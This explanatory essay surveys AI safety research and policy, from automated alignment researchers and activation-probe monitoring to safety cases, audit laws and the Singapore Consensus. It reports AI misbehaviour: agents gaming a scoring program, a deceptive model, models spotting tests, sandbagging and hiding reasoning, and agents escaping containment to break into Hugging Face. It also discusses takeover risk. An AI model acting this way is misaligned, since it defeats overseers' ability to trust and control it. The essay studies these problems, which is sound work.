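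Researchers can test many components of trustworthiness separately, though the concept as a whole may be too broad to test. NIST partly agrees, since it calls trustworthiness a social concept and leaves people to choose the measurements and the passing scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used public tests for ten specific failures, five of which match items on NIST's list fairly well.

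| Part of trustworthiness | Question that a test can answer |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the model make claims that its source doesn't support? |
| Security | Does it obey an instruction that someone has hidden in a document? |
| Privacy | Does it reveal personal information where it should not? |
| Fairness | Does a person's gender or race change how it describes them? |
| Transparency | Does it admit when it does not know? |

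Accountability depends on how a company assigns responsibility and handles complaints, so nobody can test it by questioning a model. The components of trustworthiness can also conflict. For example, NIST notes that techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce. Test results therefore don't produce a single overall grade, and a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool might reasonably accept different trade-offs from a shop choosing a chatbot.

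### Training models to behave better

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Most alignment training happens after a model has learnt to predict text. For example, to reduce sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion, developers collect examples of better answers and adjust the model's weights until it gives such answers more often. In a variant called preference optimisation, they use pairs of answers to the same question and make the better one more likely.

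Developers can't be sure how far a model will generalise from these examples, and training that fixes one failure can make another worse. Progress can also reverse from one model to the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem to the Wall Street Journal, and Zvi quotes her in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

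### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research is slow because people have to propose a method, run the experiment and check whether the improvement lasts. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a shortage of researchers rather than ideas. They built agents to study how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that this problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a request worded to get around a model's refusals).

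The August study by Chen and colleagues was broader. They did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models can do this kind of research. For each of the ten failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. They then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the score with the other agents before trying again.

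The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, a model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The researchers combined the results from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on even one test, the combined score is zero.

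The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. For each failure, a model trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up when another AI acted out new scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The comparison with humans covered seven of the ten failures. The researchers recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The recruits had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 in all. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic.

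This result does not show that AI is better than people at alignment research. The humans submitted an idea without ever seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could learn from each result and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that their participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. In addition, people had chosen the failures and the tests, which is a large part of the work.

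A stronger finding is that the agents are cheap. Each agent's use of the model cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Excluding the chips used for training, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. At these prices, a laboratory can afford to try hundreds of ideas and have people examine the best ones.

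The improved models may have become worse at other things. A method failed the capability check only if it lowered the model's score by more than the likely measurement error, roughly 11 to 13 points on these tests. The winning methods all lowered the models' instruction-following scores, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the ten failures. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it is a less convincing explanation for all ten.

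Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same training, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, the agent had tried to mislead the program that approved each method. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI more determined to maximise its score could tamper with the tests or choose only its best runs.

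The researchers also had a slightly weaker model train a stronger one, which is closer to what laboratories may do in future. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and used only about 2,400 training examples. This is impressive, but the two models were almost equally capable, so the result provides little evidence on whether people or weak models could align something far more capable than themselves.

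The ten failures are also easier to work on because researchers already have tests for them, which gave the agents a score to improve. The agents would have no such score if a new model misbehaved in a way nobody had thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

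### Tests and what they miss

Testers may give a model a fixed set of questions, have people or other models try to provoke it, or put it in a simulated office or computer network and record its actions. Companies increasingly base decisions on the results. In September, OpenAI described an alignment test that Astra had to pass before more of the company's staff could use it.

Tests can find only what their designers look for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks, which some employees had been allowed to use, failed in new ways that the pre-release tests hadn't captured. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited access. This was a sensible way to learn, but it depended on the first failures being small. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day before it announced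 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus notes that tests of a model's values can give very different answers because of simple design choices. It therefore calls for precise and repeatable measurements, as engineers expect when they test a bridge or an engine. Until researchers have such measurements, regulators need to leave wide safety margins.

A newer difficulty is that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. They might then behave better than usual or hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such abilities and behaviours as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. They make a good test score weaker evidence that the model will behave well with real customers.

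OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and halting a training run if the rate gets too high, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. In their work on the larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more likely to notice it was being tested. These measures should limit the problem, but they rely on the model showing some sign that it has noticed the test.

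### Looking inside a model and watching what it does

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes internally to explain its behaviour. One of their simpler tools is the activation probe. To build one, they record these numbers in many situations, label the situations in which the model was doing something dangerous, and train a small program to recognise the difference. The probe can then flag similar patterns as the model runs, without waiting for it to act.

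A probe detects the patterns its makers trained it to find, but it doesn't explain the model as a whole. Interpretability researchers have traced how models produce some answers, but they can't yet identify a frontier model's goals from its weights. If they could, testers would have much less reason to worry about models that behave well only during tests.

OpenAI has used probes in practice since the Hugging Face incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the probes check a model's activity at every token, which is a word or part of a word. If a probe flags something, other AI systems examine the model's actions and written reasoning and alert a person if necessary. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security breach and staff can't rule it out within another 30 minutes,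 they are supposed to pause the model. The system adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying its records of the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the security team would have received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop them. But the test was easy in one respect, because the engineers already knew about the incident when they designed the system.

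The real escape during a training run in September is better evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The pause that followed lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. The company has also built a "control room" that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so the slowest part is noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Eighteen minutes from escape to review is quick for a human organisation, but an agent can do a lot in that time.

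Monitoring can miss things, and OpenAI has found that it gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom. It also works only if those monitoring the model control the servers it runs on, so it offers no protection once an outsider has a copy of the weights.

### Manipulation and published weights

A robust model keeps working properly when conditions change or someone tries to trick it. Agents are especially vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email. An assistant that followed the instruction might send its owner's files to a stranger.

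Chen and colleagues tested whether training against prompt injection carries over to new settings. Their agents improved a model's scores on two collections of hidden instructions, and the best method also worked in a different setting, where the model was using software tools. But this model was among those whose scores for following ordinary instructions fell by 9.5 points or more, possibly because a model that learns to ignore suspicious instructions also ignores some legitimate ones.

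The biggest gap is protection against people who keep trying to bypass safeguards. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to misuse, and that companies release models with such abilities behind safeguards that attackers can consistently get past. A safeguard that stops casual users may still deter some crime, but it shouldn't be the only barrier to building a weapon.

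With open-weight models, attackers can go further and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Developers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an industry body, describes three approaches:

- Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so the model never learns from it.
- Unlearning is extra training that makes a finished model lose specific knowledge.
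- With distillation, developers can leave the original model's dangerous outputs out of the new model's training.

According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, filtering training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after a model is released. Unlearning is less dependable, and researchers are still looking for a form that survives retraining. The Singapore Consensus also recommends that developers retrain their own models for harmful purposes before publishing the weights, to find out what an attacker could achieve.

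Filtering works best for specialised knowledge that most people don't need, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. It is much less useful against cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders use the same programming skills. An agent with internet access may also be able to look up what its developers left out. The Frontier Model Forum says work continues on safeguards that are hard to bypass.

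### Systems that are safe by design

Most of these methods try to correct or contain a model that has already learnt from text. Some researchers would prefer a system whose design gives people a reason to trust it from the start. LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is working on an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Such a system could help scientists directly. It could also act as a check on other AI agents by estimating the chance that their next action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

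This approach would avoid having to give a powerful agent the right goals. But the checker would have to predict the effects of plans that people might not understand, and somebody would still have to define harm and decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies also want agents that carry out tasks, so a safer system would probably have to work alongside ordinary agents instead of replacing them.

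Any such design needs both verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification was the right one. Both are difficult for general-purpose AI. The designers of a lift can specify that its doors must stay closed while it moves, but nobody has written a complete specification of what a helpful assistant should do in every conversation. A proof that a model met an incomplete specification would not cover behaviour the specification left out.

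### Safety cases

No single method is reliable enough, so a developer needs a way to judge whether several together are sufficient. One way is to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where a failure can kill people.

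A safety case for a training run might start from the claim that agents cannot harm anyone outside the laboratory. The developer would break this into smaller claims, for example that the agents cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice if they did, and that staff could stop them in time, and give evidence for each, such as the results of attempts to break out. A critic could then challenge a particular step, and before July might have asked OpenAI what would happen if its isolation failed.

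OpenAI applied this approach to training in its September guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The guidelines focus on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, have their own models try to break out of the test environment, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

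By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own work and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company accepts that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training. It therefore cuts frontier training off from the live internet and uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still work.

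Several layers can reduce risk greatly, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four hypothetical layers misses one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are independent, all four will miss only one in 10,000, but if the same weakness defeats them all, they will still miss one in ten. Shared weaknesses are a real problem because companies increasingly use AI to supervise AI. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it for cheating. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it checks could have the same weaknesses.

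A safety case also needs a way to tell when a model has become capable enough to require stronger evidence. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which companies could raise as safety techniques improve. To exceed a limit, a company would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

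perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely words. If p rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute within one company, but it has serious weaknesses as a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from such reasoning, so a model could become far more dangerous without getting closer to the limit. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

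### People and money

Most of this research depends on a small number of specialists, and the industry they are trying to make safe is growing quickly. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that revenue from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year. It projects that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies.

Spending on safety is harder to add up because safety work overlaps with ordinary product development. Training a model to invent fewer facts makes it both more trustworthy and easier to sell. A company that counted all such work as safety could report a very large figure without doing much about loss of control. OpenAI's reported 77% rise in safety and alignment work between January and September is ambiguous for the same reason, though it is at least growth in the right direction.

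Automated research will ease some shortages if it works on problems other than those the laboratory chose. For now, it mainly saves time on proposing and testing fixes. People still have to discover new failures, build tests for them and decide whether a result is convincing, all tasks that give the agents no score to improve.

Lack of money is one obstacle, and weak incentives are another. The 2026 Singapore Consensus concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. In child safety, for example, researchers already know a fair amount about how to filter abusive images from training data and detect them online. The main difficulty is getting companies to adopt common standards.

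### What remains to be done

The two Singapore agendas are useful lists of unsolved problems. Their contributors include people from rival companies and from the United States and China. The 2026 edition sets out what researchers should do next, and is meant to complement the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the evidence.

| Area | Work set out in 2025 | Priorities added or stressed in 2026 |
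|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | More precise measurements; secure ways for outsiders to test models without being able to steal them | Tests that still work when a model recognises them; studies of how much a model helps an attacker |
| Building trustworthy systems | Specifying what a system should do, designing it accordingly and verifying the result | Lasting removal of dangerous knowledge from open-weight models; defences against hidden instructions |
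| Control | Monitoring systems after release and intervening when necessary | Ways to check AI that supervises other AI |
| Resilience of society | Treated as part of control | Faster repair of software; screening of DNA orders; shared reporting of serious incidents |

The biggest change in 2026 was making resilience a separate area, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This brings the agenda closer to the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to restriction, though it keeps prevention as well. Adding resilience is a realistic response to open-weight models, which the 2026 edition puts 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

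It is easier to agree on research than on limits, because a company can support better monitoring without giving up a product. A document that seeks consensus also leaves out whatever its contributors could not accept. The 2026 edition describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, so it doesn't settle whether companies should keep building more capable models while these problems remain open.

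### Gary Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks this kind of research is trying to fix the wrong technology. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, he argues that systems that predict the next piece of text "simply aren't built for safety". He repeats his and Katie Conrad's January 2024 argument that every guardrail must be neither too restrictive nor too permissive, and that none has achieved this effectively. He concludes that people must either curtail language models until a better technology comes along or live with the consequences.

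Filters do face the trade-off he describes. Suppose a filter checks a million requests, 100 of them malicious, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It would let through one malicious request and block about 10,000 harmless ones. A looser setting would block fewer harmless requests but miss more malicious ones. Hugging Face's staff ran into this problem when commercial models refused to help them investigate the July attack.

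But a better filter can improve this trade-off by reducing both errors at once, and so can better training. When Sonnet 5 trained a version of Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests, yet the model still came close to the released version's alignment score. Their other results also show large reductions in specific failures. This evidence contradicts Marcus if he means that language models can't be made safer.

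His claim is easier to defend if he means that nobody can guarantee their safety. None of these methods removes a failure completely, and a low failure rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Most of the evidence also comes from failures that researchers already know how to measure.

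Whether a small failure rate is tolerable depends on the use. A company can correct an occasional mistake in a meeting summary. Failures are far less tolerable in an agent that can break into computer networks, and no existing test shows that a model would never try to escape human control. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring during training, an admission that better alignment alone isn't yet enough for such agents.

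Marcus applies the choice to language models in general, but developers can also make it for one model at a time. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, because its tests showed that the newer model behaved worse. It could do this only because the tests detected the problem and the weights were still on its own servers.

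## Whether policy and research can each do without the other

OpenAI voluntarily withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but a few weeks earlier it had released GPT-6 Astra even though testers had said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, as *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts. In testing, GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was taking a safety test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading.

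### The argument for both

Researchers can develop a test or a safeguard, but they can't require companies to use it or to act on the result. Legislators can impose those requirements, but many rules need tests and standards that only researchers can supply. If the danger is close, the two groups have to work at the same time.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026): building more capable AI safely, judging how risky it is, and holding development back. Judging risk takes both research and policy, since researchers have to develop the tests and governments have to act on the results.

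Companies adopt some safety methods because they are profitable, even though research can't oblige them to. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports Hinton's view that RLHF made public chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Laws matter more for safeguards that cost money and don't appeal to customers. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

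Rules also vary in how much research they need. A law protecting whistleblowers needs none, and a compute threshold needs little more than arithmetic. But a law that allows only safe models to be sold needs a way to tell which ones are safe. Policymakers have sometimes acted before the research was ready. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of watermarks, hidden signals that let software recognise AI-generated content. Several governments had taken up the idea although it was unclear whether existing watermarks would do what those governments wanted.

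The claim that time is short is the least certain part of the argument. If dangerous AI were 20 years away, researchers could perfect their tests first and legislators could then write them into law. In *AI #194*, Zvi advises people to prepare both for great upheaval in 2027 and for reaching 2029 with life mostly normal. Someone who takes both possibilities seriously has a reason to start on policy and research now, because new laws and new methods can each take years.

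### The case for policy first

MIRI, Barnett's institute, moved from research to policy after about two decades. Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, but they turned to alignment around 2003, when Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality. At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders judged that their latest research programme had largely failed. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

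MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but the public and politicians had responded to warnings in 2023 better than it expected. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, said more bluntly that the aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. Miotti likewise wants governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot.

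A halt to training new models could work even if nobody understands alignment. Governments would only have to confirm that nobody was training one, not prove that any model was safe. If alignment will take decades, a few more researchers won't solve it before more advanced models arrive, but a treaty might delay those models long enough.

MIRI thought its policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us" but chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse. A reader replied to the announcement that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, too few to show that the problem is hopeless. The reader pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein changed the concepts they were using. This is a fair objection to despair, but nobody can plan when such a breakthrough will happen.

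Even these plans rely on research. MIRI wants the halt to last until humanity understands the problem far better, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes stopping for long enough "to find some realistic path forward". Someone has to do that work during the halt. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think people should make themselves smarter before attempting alignment, but that also needs a great deal of research. *Taking control* (2023), another policy proposal, would have frontier AI development take place in a secure international facility that kept the risk of extinction below an acceptable level, so the facility's staff would need a way to measure that risk.

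Lisa Thiergart, who dissented within MIRI, thought it should keep a substantial focus on research and direct more of that research at regulation, because nobody had worked out how to use metrics to regulate AI scientifically.

### The case for research first

Thiergart's point leads to the best argument for putting research first, which is that no rule can make a company use a method nobody has invented. A legislature that acts too early may write a poor method into law or require paperwork that protects no one. Research also spreads across borders more easily than law. Once someone publishes a good way to stop models from deceiving their users, a Chinese developer can adopt it without a treaty.

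But a law can require a result and leave the method to the developer. For example, it might forbid the release of a model until the developer has shown that it won't help a novice make a biological weapon. If no developer can show this, the law works as a ban until one can. Such a law can therefore take effect before the method exists, and it gives developers a strong reason to pay for the research.

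Rules this strict could prove far too strict if the danger turned out to be small. Better tests would let a regulator approve harmless models sooner, so even the strictest regulator has a reason to want more research.

### Two plans that combine them

The best-known joint plan for policy and research is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-five researchers, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, wrote it, and *Science* published it in May 2024. It asks big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By the estimates it cites, only 1% to 3% of AI publications at the time were about safety.

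Some of this money would go towards making AI safe, through work on honesty, robustness and interpretability. The rest would help governments regulate, through better tests of dangerous abilities and ways of judging risks to society. Governments would write rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches a certain capability and relax if progress slows. Developers would have to prove with a safety case that their plans kept risk within limits, and governments would have the power to license or halt development. Until the law was ready, companies would promise to take specific safety measures if their models showed specific dangerous abilities.

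The paper gives no calculation for the figure of one third, and safety spending is hard to measure. The links between research and rules are more persuasive. Automatic rules depend on good tests, and Bengio and colleagues observe that more reliable tests would allow smaller safety margins, so research could make regulation less burdensome for the companies it covers. They do not claim that research will succeed in time, and they say extreme government measures would be needed if safety remains too difficult.

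Paul Christiano made a more urgent case in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He co-invented RLHF and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. He estimates about a 50% chance of a takeover if AI development continues at full speed, the figure Hinton passed on. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Christiano said in the lectures that such numbers don't come from a quantitative model.

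As evidence, he points to a surge of AI results in mathematics in October that he thinks exceeded the previous decade's progress, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asks what would happen if research on AI itself sped up in the same way, though he grants that AI research is messier and depends more on computing power. He also argues that training rewards models for high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly.

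Christiano would slow AI development now because he expects slowing down to be harder later. If a company builds a dangerous model and then decides to wait, but someone steals the weights, the company faces a rival with the same model and waiting no longer keeps anyone safe. He would pause work on better algorithms until the laboratories can protect their weights and research secrets. Companies and governments would also use the time to get better at judging risk and noticing trouble, and to agree on transparency, common safety standards and international coordination.

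None of this would solve alignment. Christiano expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of models, but he doubts that any single approach has more than an even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. He thinks his own research organisation, the Alignment Research Center, has a chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. If developers tried three independent approaches, each with a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one works, but they would still have to find out which.

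In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi accepts that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could grow into a takeover, but lists ways it might stop short. For example, the AI might stop once it gets its reward, or the staff might notice in time.

### A timing example

Suppose that dangerous AI is 24 months away and that researchers, at their present speed, need 60 months to develop adequate safety methods. These numbers are invented. If policy delays the danger by d months and extra effort makes research s times as fast, the methods are ready in time when:

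60 / s ≤ 24 + d

| Scenario | Methods ready (months) | Danger arrives (months) | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 24 | No |
| 12-month delay | 60 | 36 | No |
| Research twice as fast | 30 | 24 | No |
| 12-month delay and research twice as fast | 30 | 36 | Yes |
| Research twice as fast, but methods only 40 months away at the start | 20 | 24 | Yes |
| Delay and faster research, but methods 120 months away at the start | 60 | 36 | No |
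| Delay and faster research, but AI development also twice as fast | 30 | 24 | No |

The delay would have to last 36 months without faster research, and research would have to go 2.5 times as fast without a delay. Combining them allows a shorter delay and a smaller speedup, because each makes the other more useful. For example, a 12-month delay gives researchers 12 months of progress at their present speed but 24 months' worth at double speed.

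Within the plan, the delay can begin at any point in the first 24 months, but research has to reach double speed by month 12. If hiring people and building tools takes longer than that, the methods will arrive after month 36. Christiano's worry about theft is a reason not to leave the delay to the last moment either.

People who disagree about AI policy often have different rows of the table in mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In a sequel on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement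 is probably necessary. If the methods are 120 months away, a three-year delay is needed even if research goes twice as fast.

AI may also speed up the work that makes it dangerous. In the last row, the danger would arrive in 12 months if there were no delay, and the 12-month delay only restores the original date. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast makes this a realistic concern. There is less reason to assume that safety research will keep pace, and Zvi mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

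The example leaves out some difficulties. A pause could slow safety research if researchers need newer models to study, and nobody will know for certain when a method is adequate. Even where faster research alone is enough in the table, a law might still be necessary to make every developer use the resulting method.

### What an audit law would need

Reuel and colleagues use the term technical AI governance for technical work that helps people govern AI. Unlike alignment research, it doesn't try to make the models themselves safer. It can show governments where a rule is necessary, help them choose between rules, and supply enforcement tools, such as a device that reports a chip's location.

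Mandatory audits show how much of this work remains. Illinois will soon require them, and the June draft in Congress would have too. Suppose a law requires an independent auditor to confirm twice a year that a developer's models don't pose an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The table draws on problems that Reuel et al. and Bengio et al. consider unsolved.

| What the auditor has to do | What is possible now | What lacks a reliable method |
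|---|---|---|
| Define unacceptable risk | List particular dangers, such as help with a biological weapon | Estimating the total risk to society |
| Test what the model can do | Show that it has a dangerous ability | Showing that it lacks one |
| Test how it tends to behave | Count failures in a set of tests | Ruling out good behaviour put on for the test |
| Examine the model closely | Work inside the company under supervision | Giving many outsiders deep access without making theft easier |
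| Link the report to the product | Compare the company's records | Proving that customers are using the model the auditor tested |

Auditors can find much more when they have greater access to a model. An auditor who can only send it questions sees only its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also study the model's internal calculations. Bengio and colleagues want auditors to have this access from the start of development, along with permission to train the model further. Further training can bring out a dangerous ability that the original tests missed.

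There may also be too few auditors. METR's small team took 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic. At that pace, a team could finish four audits a year, so twice-yearly audits of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take three teams. A full audit would cover far more than one question.

An audit law could still be useful in 2027 if it required things auditors can verify. They could check whether a company ran the tests it had promised, kept complete records, reported its incidents and limited who could copy the weights. This is close to what auditors do in other industries. A clean report would mean that the company had kept its promises, but it wouldn't establish that the model was safe. An agency could add harder requirements as researchers found ways to test them.

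Reuel and colleagues warn that a government could use hardware for monitoring AI chips to spy on the chips' legitimate users. They also say that solving every technical problem on their list would not solve AI governance, because some questions, such as which countries get a say in the rules, aren't technical.

### Whether safety research makes AI safer

Some people doubt that funding safety research makes AI much safer. RLHF began as an attempt to align models with what people want, but it also helped start the commercial race. A company could even present ordinary progress as safety work, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call "safetywashing".

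They tested how easily this could happen. They calculated a single capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 tests of general ability. They then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on tests that people use to measure safety.

Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the correlation was 62.1%. The tests of general capability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two "alignment" tests tracked capability about as closely as another capability test would. A company could therefore raise its alignment score just by training a bigger model.

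This is strong evidence against using those two tests to measure safety, but weaker evidence against safety research. People vote for helpful answers, and we can learn little from their votes about whether a model would break out of a test environment. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. The later study by Chen and colleagues suggests that safety and capability can move in different directions, since its alignment gains came with slightly worse instruction-following. Ren and colleagues sensibly recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report how closely it tracks capability.

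Stephen Casper, the first author of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, has a different objection. He supports slowing AI down but would prefer less research on alignment, according to Shapira, who debated him on a podcast. Casper worries less about rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies wielding extremely powerful AI. On that view, a model that reliably obeys its owner could make things worse. The objection applies much less to research that helps outsiders inspect a company's models, since that would also help keep the company in check.

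### Whether rules protect the largest companies

Rules can also entrench large firms. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but 10% if it were $50 million. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or promoting rules that suit itself.

Thresholds reduce this problem. Bengio and colleagues would focus on the few most powerful systems, which are trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and exempt small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. A start-up that can afford such a computer can also afford an audit. A halt is harder to make fair, because whoever had the best model when the halt began would keep the lead until it ended.

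### Where the next dollar should go

Even if AI needs both policy and research, a donor or a young researcher still has to decide what to do next. One principle for deciding is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. The idea is to speed up technologies that protect people and delay those that endanger them, so that the protection exists first. A donor following this principle would fund better security for model weights before funding a more persuasive chatbot.

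The principle is hard to apply because people are bad at guessing which work is protective. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which safety tests would measure capability. A donor can at least ask whether a company would do the work anyway to sell its product. If so, the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

The principle also doesn't settle the choice between policy and research. In the timing example, the first doubling of research speed saves 30 months and the next saves only 15, while each extra month of delay adds one month. At some point it therefore makes sense to put the next dollar into delay, but that point depends on what faster research and delay would each cost, which nobody knows well.

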